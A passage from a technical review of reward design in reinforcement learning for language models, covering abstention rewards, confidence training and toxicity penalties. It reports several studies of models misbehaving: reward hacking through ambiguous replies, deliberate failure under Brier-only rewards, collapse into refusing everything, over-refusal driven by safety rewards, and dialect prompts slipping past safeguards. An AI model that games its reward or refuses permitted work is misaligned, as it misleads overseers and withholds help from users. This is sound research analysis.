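| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6% | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5% |

Both stages matter. Using the KARL reward from the start left Llama at 36.0% correct, with half of the questions unanswered. Using the plain reward for the whole first stage eliminated abstentions, so the second stage had none to reward and couldn't restore them.

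KARL kept more correct answers than the three-way reward, but also produced more false ones. For Llama, correct answers rose by 7.8 points and false ones by 5.2, so KARL is the better choice only if an error is less than 1.5 times as bad as a correct answer is good. For Qwen the limit is 0.75, so the three-way reward still wins by its own scoring. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first for both models, using a reliability score that penalises a model for abstaining heavily and getting few answers right. A developer of a medical tool might reasonably prefer the model that abstains more.

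KARL's results also depend on its training questions. When Gao and colleagues trained on questions the original model already got right about 90% of the time, the policy abstained on only 0.5% of test questions and answered 51% incorrectly, because the training set had too few questions it could not answer.

The study also found a form of reward hacking. When a single judge sorted replies into correct, wrong and abstaining, the policy learned to write ambiguous replies, which the judge could count as correct if they happened to contain the answer and as abstaining if they did not. Gao and colleagues now use a program that first checks for phrases such as "I don't know" and passes only the remaining replies to the judge.

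*TIAR* (2026) proposes a graded version of the same idea. It rewards abstention with $1 - 2\hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the estimated success rate on that question. Abstaining earns +1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all do. By the paper's own formulas, the break-even point is still 50%, although the paper presents the new reward as an improvement on that fixed threshold. An attempt earns $2\hat{p} - 1$ on average, which equals the abstention reward only when $\hat{p} = 1/2$. On either side of that point, the new reward doubles the gap between attempting and abstaining, so it changes how strongly the policy learns to abstain but not when it should.

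### Correcting refusals batch by batch

Abstaining is easier for a search agent than answering, because it takes one step, while finding the answer may take many queries to a search tool. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained such an agent from Qwen2.5-7B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a small fixed reward for abstaining. The abstention reward sets the threshold for answering, so a reward of 0.05 should make the agent answer whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being right, but it abstained on 99.9% of questions.

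GRPO's normalisation probably explains the gap between theory and result. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, it magnifies the 0.05 just as it magnified the 0.1 deduction for consulting safety rules. The threshold formula gives the best final policy but doesn't guarantee training will reach it.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy has two parts. Before training with abstention, they estimate the agent's success rate $p$ on each question, using a version trained without it. The base reward for abstaining is then

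$$r_{\text{base}} = 1 - \max(p,\,0.05)^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. For a question the agent gets right 40% of the time, $\gamma = 1$ gives an abstention reward of 0.6, so abstaining pays better than answering. With $\gamma = 0.2$ the reward is 0.17, and answering pays better. At that setting the break-even success rate is about 25%, equivalent to charging only a third of a point for an error.

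The second part corrects the reward as training proceeds. Let $\mu$ be the share of abstentions expected in a batch, which is the average of $r_{\text{base}}$ over its questions, and let $m$ be the share observed. The reward becomes

$$r = \begin{cases} r_{\text{base}} - \dfrac{m-\mu}{1-\mu}\,(1 + r_{\text{base}}) & \text{if } m \ge \mu \\[2ex] r_{\text{base}} + \dfrac{\mu-m}{\mu}\,(1 - r_{\text{base}}) & \text{if } m < \mu \end{cases}$$

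Suppose the expected share of abstentions is 20% and the base reward for abstaining is 0.17. If the agent abstains on 60% of the batch, the reward drops to −0.42, below the 0 for a wrong answer. If it abstains on only 10%, the reward rises to 0.58, making abstaining attractive again on the 40% question. Zhang and colleagues smooth the observed rate over successive steps and change the reward only in discrete jumps, so that it doesn't shift with chance variation between batches.

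This agent's training signal combines correctness with judges' scores for whether its citations cover the needed evidence and whether any are redundant. Zhang and colleagues normalise each score separately before adding them, and they remove the KL penalty. The table gives averages over three benchmarks of multi-step questions for agents that had first learned from 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model.

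| Abstention reward | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% |
| Adjusted, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| Adjusted, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 48.4% | 21.0% | 30.6% |

The adjusted reward with $\gamma = 0.2$ produced about as many false answers as a fixed reward of 0.2, but its accuracy was 4.1 points higher. This advantage mostly disappeared at more cautious settings. Compared with a fixed reward of 0.4, $\gamma = 0.5$ raised the share of correct answers by 1.5 points and the share of false answers by 1.7 points.

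The case for the method is stronger for agents trained without the warm-up, where the fixed reward had failed completely. With $\gamma = 0.2$, these agents gave 45.9% correct answers and abstained 24.6% of the time. False answers fell to 29.5%, from 49.0% with no reward for abstaining. The main comparison doesn't separate the effects of the batch correction and the estimates for each question, and it covers only one model of modest size.

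Zhang and colleagues also warn that the agent may abstain more on subjects its training data cover poorly, such as minority cultures and topics related to low-resource languages, because the reward for abstaining is higher on questions the model used to get wrong. People who ask about those subjects would then be told more often that there is not enough information, and average scores would not show this.

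## Training confidence and applying the error penalty only in use

The remedies described so far all change the reward for abstaining during training. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, argue instead for removing abstention from training. They agree that an error penalty suits a rational agent, which would answer exactly when its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1+λ). But a language model learns through many small steps, each of which slightly raises the average reward of its current policy, rather than by working out the best policy from the scoring rule. Those steps can lead to a model that answers nothing, including questions it would almost always get right.

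One alternative to penalizing errors during training is to make the model answer every training question and report how confident it is. The error penalty then applies only in use, when the developer withholds answers whose confidence is too low. The experiments below all score answers or forecasts against known outcomes, and none includes a learned reward.

### How training can end in silence

Che and colleagues treat abstention as a gate. The model answers a question with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry formula and $v$ is a number the model computes from the question. A $v$ of 2 gives an 88% chance of answering, and a $v$ of −7 gives about 0.1%. If an answer has a chance $q$ of being right, answering earns $m = q - \lambda(1-q)$ on average, and abstaining earns 0. For a single question, training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$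 moves $v$ in proportion to

$$\sigma'(v)\,\big[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big], \qquad \sigma'(v) = \sigma(v)\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)$$

where $v_0$ is the starting value. Inside the brackets, $m$ is the push from the reward, and the other term is the pull of the KL penalty back towards the starting model. The factor in front multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when $v$ is −7. A model that almost never answers gets almost no feedback on answering, and the force that should bring it back weakens by the same factor.

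The KL penalty for never answering is also limited. If the starting model answers 99% of questions, a model that answers none has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6. With $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty is 0.046 points per question. Measuring the divergence in the other direction, by averaging over the starting model's responses, would make the penalty infinite, but RLHF doesn't normally do this.

The shrinking factor can't silence a capable model by itself. Collapse also requires three conditions:

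- **Answering everything loses points on average.** This holds whenever average accuracy is below λ/(1+λ). The earlier contrast between Granite and Qwen fits this condition.
- **Questions share a bounded readout.** The model computes $v$ for every question from the same few parameters, using a signal that varies only within fixed limits. A push to answer fewer hard questions then lowers $v$ on easy ones too. If every question had its own separate $v$, a weak KL penalty would let nearly all of them settle on the correct side of the threshold.
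- **Abstention is an action.** The model chooses during training whether to answer, so it can stop producing the answers it would need to learn from.

A made-up example shows why the average reward rises in the meantime. Suppose λ is 4.5, so the threshold is 82%. The model gets 25% of hard questions and 95% of easy ones right, and four-fifths of the questions are hard. Answering a hard question loses 3.13 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.73.

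| Policy | Average reward per question |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −2.36 |
| Answer nothing | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | +0.15 |

Never answering achieves 94% of the possible improvement in reward between answering everything and following the ideal policy. The training curve would climb steeply and level off near the maximum reward, just as it would if training had succeeded. In the simplified model that Che and colleagues analyse, the remaining loss is roughly inversely proportional to training time, because updates get smaller as the model answers less often.

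The model can eventually start answering easy questions again, because the few answers it still samples gradually train the gate to separate easy questions from hard ones. With a bounded readout, however, this can take much longer than any realistic training run.

### How group normalisation erases the chosen penalty

GRPO adds another problem when the model rarely answers. For example, a group might contain seven abstentions and one answer, again with λ = 4.5.

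| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer | +1 | −4.5 |
| Group mean | 0.13 | −0.56 |
| Group standard deviation | 0.33 | 1.49 |
| Advantage of the answer | +2.65 | −2.65 |

The penalty for an error is 4.5 times the reward for a right answer, yet a lone wrong answer and a lone right answer get advantages of the same size. The lone answer's reward also determines the group's standard deviation, so dividing by that deviation removes the reward's magnitude and keeps its sign. In a group of $G$ responses, the lone answer's advantage is $\pm\sqrt{G-1}$ for any λ. On average, the update therefore favours answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds one half, just as it would with λ = 1.

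Under the intended rule, the model should abstain on a question it gets right 70% of the time. But the normalised advantage of answering averages +1.06, so training makes answers more likely. As answers become more common, each one affects the standard deviation less, so the larger penalty takes effect again and training makes answers less likely. If each question has its own gate, these two effects balance when about one response in $G$ is an answer. For questions where the model's accuracy is between the 50% and 82% thresholds, the abstention rate then depends on the group size and hardly at all on the penalty the developer chose.

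Che and colleagues checked this by training a four-parameter gate on a signal from a frozen language model. Once answers were rarer than about one per group, changing λ did not affect the updates. Increasing the group size from 64 to 256 responses lowered the answer rate at which this happened by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted factor of 4.

Subtracting only the mean avoids the problem. When every response in a group abstains, discarding the group and sampling another doesn't prevent collapse, because the average update per sampled response stays the same. *UCPO* (2026) keeps rewards for uncertainty in training but normalises definite and uncertain responses separately.

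### The collapse in a full language model

To test the theory on a whole model, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short trivia questions with λ = 4.5. The first token had to be either a symbol for answering or a symbol for refusing, so the researchers could read the exact probability of an answer. Before this training, the model's accuracy was 15–35% on four-fifths of the training questions and at least 90% on the rest. They did not divide by the standard deviation, so normalisation could not have caused the collapse.

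The researchers tracked 500 easy questions kept out of training. Within ten steps, the model's median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

The control runs used the same random numbers and kept the KL penalty, but removed the reward signal from the hard questions. The median probability stayed at 1.000 throughout, so the losses on hard questions had caused the silence on easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was 0 and the KL gradient was below 0.000000001. The reward gradient in the control was 108.

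The larger Qwen2.5-7B, trained only once, refused more often from the start. When it had the option to refuse, it answered only about half of the questions it could get right. Its answer rate also collapsed within ten steps and stayed at about one in 10,000 for roughly 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The median returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model was still refusing many easy questions. In the control, the median rose to 0.93 within ten steps and then to 1.0.

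The control makes this good evidence about the cause of the collapse, but much weaker evidence about how often ordinary training would collapse in the same way. The researchers built the question mix to meet their first condition, and a penalty of 4.5 is harsh. Both models belong to one family, and all the questions were short. Refusing took a single token, which probably made it unusually easy to learn. Refusals in free text remain untested, and the proof doesn't cover an ordinary language model in which answers and refusals share all their parameters.

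TruthRL also penalised errors, but it reduced false answers without making the model stop answering. Che and colleagues see no contradiction, because TruthRL set λ to 1, which left normalisation no other value to erase, and because retrieved web pages may have made answering score better on average than abstaining. The explanation based on retrieval fits the runs that used it, where the Llama model got more answers right than wrong even before training, but it fits the runs without retrieval less well. In those runs, the model trained with the binary reward answered every question and was wrong more often than right, which would lose points at λ = 1. Yet the model trained with the three-way reward still answered more than half of the questions.

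That result is consistent with the theory, since the first condition isn't sufficient for collapse. But it suggests that average accuracy alone is a poor warning sign. If a model's internal signals separate easy questions from hard ones well, it might not lower all its gates together.

A learned reward that favours answers over abstentions would shift the first condition by lowering the accuracy at which answering breaks even. With the earlier gap of 2.2 points, answering everything in the example above would still lose points at λ = 4.5 but not at λ = 3. Such a reward could therefore prevent this collapse, but it would do so by encouraging the guesses the penalty is meant to stop.

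### Answer every time and report a confidence

The repair that Che and colleagues propose requires an answer to every training question and a reported confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. With $Y = 1$ for a right answer and $Y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$r = \alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 to evaluate weather forecasts. If the model has a chance $q$ of being right, it maximizes its expected reward by reporting $c = q$, whatever the value of $\alpha$. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to $c$ is $2(q - c)$. This is large whenever $c$ is far from $q$, so the feedback doesn't disappear at a confidence of 0 as it does when a gate closes.

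The correctness term is there because the Brier score by itself can reward a model for getting worse. With an honest report, the expected reward comes to

$$\alpha q + 1 - q(1-q)$$

When $\alpha$ is 0, a model that has a 30% chance of being right and reports 30% confidence scores 0.79 on average. If it instead gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and reports a confidence of 0, it scores 1, the same as for a correct answer given with full confidence. On any question where the model is less than 50% likely to be right, a small loss of accuracy also raises its average score, as long as its reported confidence falls to match.

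With $\alpha = 1$, the honest attempt scores higher than the deliberate failure, 1.09 to 1. But the incentive to improve is very weak when accuracy is near zero, since raising accuracy from 0 to 1% adds only 0.0001 to the score. With $\alpha = 2$, the same improvement adds 0.0101, about a hundred times as much. This is why Che and colleagues recommend a correctness weight above 1.

After training, the developer chooses the error penalty λ and withholds any answer whose reported confidence is below λ/(1+λ). The same model can then serve a quiz app with a 50% threshold and a medical tool with a 90% threshold, without retraining.

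This arrangement is closely related to the error penalty. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging the error-penalty score over many thresholds produces a reward for honest confidence. A reported confidence of $c$ counts as an answer at every threshold $t$ below $c$. Each threshold has weight $2(1-t)$, so lower thresholds, which penalize errors less, count for more. A right answer then earns $1-(1-c)^2$ in total and a wrong one $-c^2$, which is the formula above with $\alpha = 1$, apart from the constant. Training confidence this way therefore applies a range of error penalties at once, instead of making the model learn a separate decision to abstain.

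Che and colleagues tested the repair with $\alpha = 2$ on the same mix of questions. The share of easy questions on which the small model's confidence exceeded the 82% threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy on easy questions rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run of the 7B model, the share above the threshold ended at 98% and accuracy at 94%. The small model would still have withheld about a fifth of the easy answers, which the researchers attribute to the simple linear layer that read its confidence from its internal state.

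A chatbot that writes "80% sure" lacks that layer and samples its confidence as text, so the feedback on a particular number can still fade if the model almost never writes it. Che and colleagues expect this to be harmless in practice only because language models start out overconfident and so seldom begin near a confidence of 0.

### Tests with written confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained models to write their confidence, using the same reward with $\alpha = 1$. In their method, RLCR, the model reasons about a question, answers it, analyses what might be wrong with the answer and then gives its confidence as a number. They used GRPO without a KL penalty and without dividing by the standard deviation.

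The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of those paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The table shows accuracy and calibration error on HotpotQA and six other datasets. To compute calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy.

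| Training signal | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness, with half credit for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54.0% | 0.35 |
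| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.00 | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| Correctness plus Brier score (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lost less than a point of accuracy. The second model did almost as well there, but it requires training and running another large network. When trained with the Brier score alone, the model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, as the formula predicts.

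The model in the abstention row had never learned to state a confidence, and the researchers told it not to abstain during the test. Its higher calibration error therefore doesn't show that it would give users more false answers than RLCR with a threshold.

Thresholds depend on the model's confidence staying accurate on unfamiliar questions, and a calibration error of 0.21 is large. If all of that error came from overconfidence, answers reported at 80% confidence would be right only about 60% of the time, and a developer using an 80% threshold would let through about twice as many errors as intended. MIT News points out that a wrong answer reported with high confidence can be worse than a wrong answer alone, because people have no reason to seek a second opinion.

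Results on mathematics were similar. Calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 while accuracy hardly changed (72.7% against 72.9%). On other subjects, the model trained on mathematics with RLCR was 1.6 points less accurate than the one trained on correctness alone.

Later studies found a larger cost. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, retrained three models on mathematics:

| Model | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, RLCR |
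|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |

The distilled Llama model lost more than seven points of accuracy, while its calibration improved modestly. Lee and Lee propose an alternative method that also asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning. On the same model, this method reached 56.7% accuracy, recovering a little over half of the loss, with a calibration error of 0.25.

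Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, also found that RLCR reduced accuracy. Their explanation is that even in an overconfident model, more confident responses tend to be right more often, so an update that makes confident responses rarer can also make right answers rarer. Their method scores the reasoning for correctness and only the confidence tokens for calibration. On five mathematics benchmarks, it matched the accuracy of correctness-only training and beat RLCR by 4.3%. Both groups were promoting their own alternative to RLCR, so neither is neutral, but both found that RLCR reduced accuracy.

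The relative weight of correctness matters more than these differences between methods. Tan and colleagues varied this weight in experiments with Qwen2.5-3B. The table shows accuracy on the hardest questions in two mathematics datasets and at three difficulty levels in a HotpotQA set with missing paragraphs.

| Training signal | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard |
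|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier ($\alpha = 1$) | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier counted double ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the Brier score counts double, deliberately failing gives a higher expected reward than an honest attempt on any question the model has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly. Consistent with this incentive, the model lost more than half of its right answers to hard questions on HotpotQA, but only about a sixth of those to easy ones. Some responses said "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, so the model had started abstaining again even though the reward gave no separate credit for it. The same weighting did almost no harm on BigMath, so a developer who tested a faulty reward on only one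 dataset could miss the fault.

Equal weighting stayed within about two points of correctness-only training on these hard questions. It is unclear whether a weight of 2 would recover the accuracy that RLCR lost in the other studies, because the experiments with weights of 1 and 2 used different models and data.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also harm confidence training. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to forecast whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a cell, using a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. The calibration error was 0.29 with standard GRPO and 0.04 without the division. When forecasts cluster on one side of 50%, the division shrinks the penalty for the less likely outcome, so extreme forecasts score better than they should. The choice of normalisation therefore still matters when the error penalty is moved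 out of training.

All of these tests use questions with one checkable answer. A single confidence figure is of little use for a biography with 30 claims, two of which may be false. Tan and colleagues cite an extension that attaches a confidence to each sentence and scores it against a judge's verdict on whether the sentence is correct. That would let a developer withhold individual sentences, but it makes the reward depend on a judge again. If the Brier score is combined with a learned reward and annotators prefer confident answers, the learned reward may push the stated confidence back up.

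## Whether toxicity and safety penalties change behaviour beyond their target

Researchers disagree about what else a toxicity penalty changes. The penalty depends on a classifier's or a judge's opinion of the text, because toxicity can't be checked against a reference the way a factual answer can. Some argue that a well-aimed penalty doesn't affect the model's other behaviour, because a harmless answer triggers no deduction. Others argue that penalties also suppress harmless speech, especially speech by or about minorities, and teach models to refuse safe requests.

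A penalty could have side effects if the classifier flags harmless text, because the policy then learns to avoid that text. Even if the classifier makes no mistakes, an update that discourages a toxic answer to one prompt may also change the answers to harmless prompts that the network represents similarly.

### From a toxicity score to a reward

Much of the research on toxic output relies on the Perspective API, a classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit trained on online comments. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion. The classifier returns a score from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely the text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*). An obvious but mild insult can therefore score higher than a veiled threat.

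The standard test, RealToxicityPrompts, contains about 100,000 sentence openings from English web pages, about 22,000 of them toxic. In the original set-up, the model continues each opening 25 times, by 20 tokens. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over the prompts:

$$\text{EMT} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{j=1,\dots,25} T(y_j)\Big]$$

where $T(y_j)$ is the classifier's score for continuation $j$. A companion measure, the *probability of toxicity*, is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5. Both measures rise with the number of attempts. If 1% of the continuations of every prompt scored above 0.5, the probability of toxicity would be 22% with 25 attempts and 5% with five. The studies below used 25, 20 and 5 attempts, so their figures are not comparable with one another.

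In training, a developer can turn the score into a hard penalty with a threshold, or subtract $\lambda\,T(y)$ from the learned reward directly.

Suppose the classifier gives a harmless reply a toxicity score of 0.3 because it contains the word "gay". With $\lambda = 3$, the reply loses 0.9, enough to cancel a reward lead that would give it a 71% chance of being preferred. If every reply to the prompt loses the same amount, the deduction doesn't affect which replies the policy favours. But when the mention is optional, as in a story whose hero may or may not be gay, the policy gets a higher reward by leaving it out.

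Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, tried to make their toxicity classifier less likely to treat identity terms as signs of toxicity. Using about 1.8 million comments published by Jigsaw, they trained it to predict whether a comment is toxic and, separately, which gender, religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation it mentions. The extra training raised the share of toxic comments it caught from 71% to 90%, and the share of its flags that were correct from 83% to 89%.

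Faal and colleagues used PPO to train the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The reward was the classifier's output minus a KL penalty, with no model of human preferences. They scored the results with the Perspective API and also tested the model on prompts from BOLD, a set of Wikipedia sentence openings about people from different groups. Perplexity in the table measures how unlike ordinary text the continuations are, so lower is usually better.

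| Prompts | Probability of toxicity, before | After | Perplexity, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic web text | 70.0% | 4.0% | – | – |
| Nontoxic web text | 23.4% | 0.5% | – | – |
| Women | 52.5% | 2.2% | 71.2 | 77.7 |
| Men | 43.4% | 2.0% | 73.5 | 76.2 |
| African Americans | 44.7% | 1.8% | 83.4 | 78.2 |
| European Americans | 37.4% | 1.8% | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| Religions | 45.3% | 2.0% | 71.2 | 95.1 |

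Toxicity fell steeply for every group, and for most groups the text stayed about as natural as before. Text about religion became noticeably less natural, with perplexity up by a third, even though the classifier was built to avoid this kind of bias. BOLD is also an easy test, because it consists of Wikipedia prose and includes no dialect.

When Faal and colleagues removed the KL penalty, the model completed a sentence about two Asian girls with a few harmless words followed by one meaningless syllable repeated over and over. The reward did not penalise this output because nonsense is not toxic. A learned reward would normally penalise such text.

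### What detoxification did to minority dialects and topics

The best-known evidence of harm dates from 2021 and doesn't involve reinforcement learning. Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind used a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They tried removing documents with high Perspective scores from its training data, filtering its output with a second classifier, and steering its internal states away from toxicity. The strictest data filter kept 22% of the documents. Combined with the output filter, it cut the probability of toxicity on toxic prompts from 87% to 8%.

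Human raters agreed with the classifier that the treated models were less toxic. But after strong detoxification, they judged that most of the continuations the classifier still rated as very likely toxic were not toxic. With the strictest data filter, 30% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 for toxicity contained the word "gay". Lowering the scores further would mostly have meant removing harmless sentences.

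The strictest filter also made the model worse at predicting every kind of text, but not equally. Loss rose more on text about actresses than on text about actors, more on text about minority ethnic groups than on text about European Americans, and more on tweets in African-American English (also called African American Language or AAVE) than on those in white-aligned English. A classifier built on the filtered model's internal states was slightly worse at recognising toxicity, so removing toxic text also removed some information useful for detecting it.

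They also show that if a filter always passes at least a share $\varepsilon$ of the drafts, it can raise the loss per token by at most $-\ln(\varepsilon)/n$ on a document of $n$ tokens. For $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and 100 tokens, the limit is 0.014, which is negligible. Yet such a filter could reject every draft that mentions an actress whenever another draft is available. A small gap in loss between groups therefore doesn't rule out harm, though a large gap is evidence of it.

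Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four detoxification techniques on a larger GPT-2. They compared tweets in African-American English with rewrites in white-aligned English, so that only the dialect differed. Before detoxification, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English versions. Strengthening one steering method raised this ratio to almost 400. A different steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity. Crowdworkers who read continuations of 100 prompts found that all the detoxified models strayed further from the topic when the prompt was in African-American English.

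Xu and colleagues blame the toxicity labels. Annotators who don't know a dialect misread it as offensive, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so the names of those groups appear disproportionately in text labelled toxic. If that is right, any method that relies on such labels has the same problem, including a reward based on them.

A reward may have a weaker effect, though, because a penalty acts only on what the model writes, whereas filtering the training data removes dialect that the model would have learned to read. A KL penalty also keeps the model close to its starting point. The 400-fold ratio came from strongly steering the model's output as it wrote, not from training it with a reward. Part of the measured bias may also come from the tool used to score toxicity. Welbl and colleagues' filtered model had a probability of toxicity of 22% with prompts in African-American English,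 against 14% with white-aligned prompts, but human raters found no clear difference (average scores of 0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors about as large).

### Do newer reward and guard models share the bias?

A learned reward could offset a penalty's bias or add to it. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 preference examples and on rule-based translations of them into African-American English. All 17 matched the recorded preferences less often on the translated versions, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one example, a user asks for a partner's phone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English, but it scored the reply that gave the PIN higher when the request and replies were in African-American English.

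All 17 reward models also scored mainstream replies above those translated into the dialect, even when the user wrote in dialect. A policy trained on such rewards would learn to answer everyone in mainstream English, with or without a toxicity penalty. It is less clear whether that is a fault. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it less trustworthy than one that didn't.

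The evidence is weakened by the possibility that the translations read badly. Speakers rated the output of one of the two translation tools only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On human-written pairs, mostly tweets, six reward models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured the dialect and two showed no significant preference. But those texts had no prompts and did not resemble a chatbot's replies, so these results are also inconclusive.

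Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, had ten reward models score the same correct answer to reasoning problems posed in standard English and in a dialect, and found no uniform penalty for the dialect. Eight models showed a significant difference, but its direction depended on the task. On average, the models slightly favoured standard English on algorithm problems and the dialect on planning problems. Single words typical of the dialect scored higher than words typical of standard English.

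Yang's comparison changes only the question. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so a shift in reward that affects all of those answers equally cancels out and does not affect training. Mire and colleagues varied the replies, and a bias among replies to the same prompt does change which ones training reinforces. Neither study trained a policy, so both show an incentive but not its effect on a trained model's behaviour.

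Guard models, which developers train to flag unsafe prompts and responses, have largely replaced comment classifiers as a source of safety rewards. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) reports that guard models recognise hateful text well, especially when it is machine-written, but are poor at detecting stereotypes about groups. A penalty based on such a guard would discourage slurs but not politely worded stereotypes. It would therefore lower the policy's measured toxicity without necessarily reducing its prejudice.

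Tests on finished models support some of the earlier findings and contradict others. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, collected more than 24,000 responses from two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. Some prompts stated the user's identity, and others only used a dialect such as African-American English or Singlish. Stating an identity raised refusals, and for Black users it also moved the answers further from a reference text. Writing in dialect did not have the same effect, and it sometimes got past safeguards and produced less sanitised answers. If the models had simply learned that dialect is toxic, they should have refused dialect prompts more often. The effect of naming a group fits the earlier findings better, and *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that refusals vary with the group a request is about. But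 these models went through many stages of training, so the studies can't show whether a reward caused the pattern.

### Do safety rewards make models refuse too much?

Over-refusal is easier to measure than lost dialect coverage. XSTest, a 2024 benchmark, contains both safe requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, and unsafe requests. It measures over-refusal as the share of safe requests that a chatbot refuses or a guard model flags. For a guard model, this share is the false-positive rate.

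A guard can score well overall and still have a high false-positive rate. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents a guard with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 97.9 out of 100 on the WildJailbreak test set, yet it flags 9% of the safe prompts. These figures imply that the test set has about ten unsafe prompts for each safe one, so false alarms barely affect the score. In ordinary use, most prompts are safe, so most of the guard's flags could be false alarms, as with Llama 2's safety threshold.

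The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of guard models, provides the clearest result on training. The developers first trained a 4-billion-parameter chat model with the guard's verdict as the only reward. The model became almost perfectly safe by refusing an extremely high share of requests, and its win rate on a benchmark of hard user questions dropped slightly. A second version used a hybrid reward that also penalised excessive refusals. Its safety rate rose from about 60% to over 97%, without the surge in refusals.

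This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which each penalty on other responses makes a needless refusal relatively more rewarding unless something else lowers its reward. It also fits the results for OpenAI's rule-based rewards, where direct deductions for bad refusals kept over-refusal low. On this evidence, a safety reward alone raises over-refusal, and adding a term that discourages needless refusals prevents most of the increase. The two Qwen runs used the same guard, so changing the reward was enough to reduce over-refusal.

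A counterweight doesn't explain why the model confuses safe and unsafe requests in the first place. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces the confusion to pretraining. When training changes the answer to one prompt $x$, the answer to another prompt $x'$ moves too, by an amount that depends on a similarity $K(x', x)$ between them. To a first approximation,

$$\text{change on } x' \;\approx\; K(x', x) \times \text{push on } x$$

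The paper finds that base models have learned to treat truly toxic prompts and prompts that only seem toxic as highly similar. Training a model to refuse the first kind therefore also teaches it to refuse the second, even if the classifier labels every prompt correctly. The paper proposes contrastive training, which pushes the two kinds of prompt apart. This reduced over-refusal while preserving safety and general ability, although it was tested only on models of limited size.

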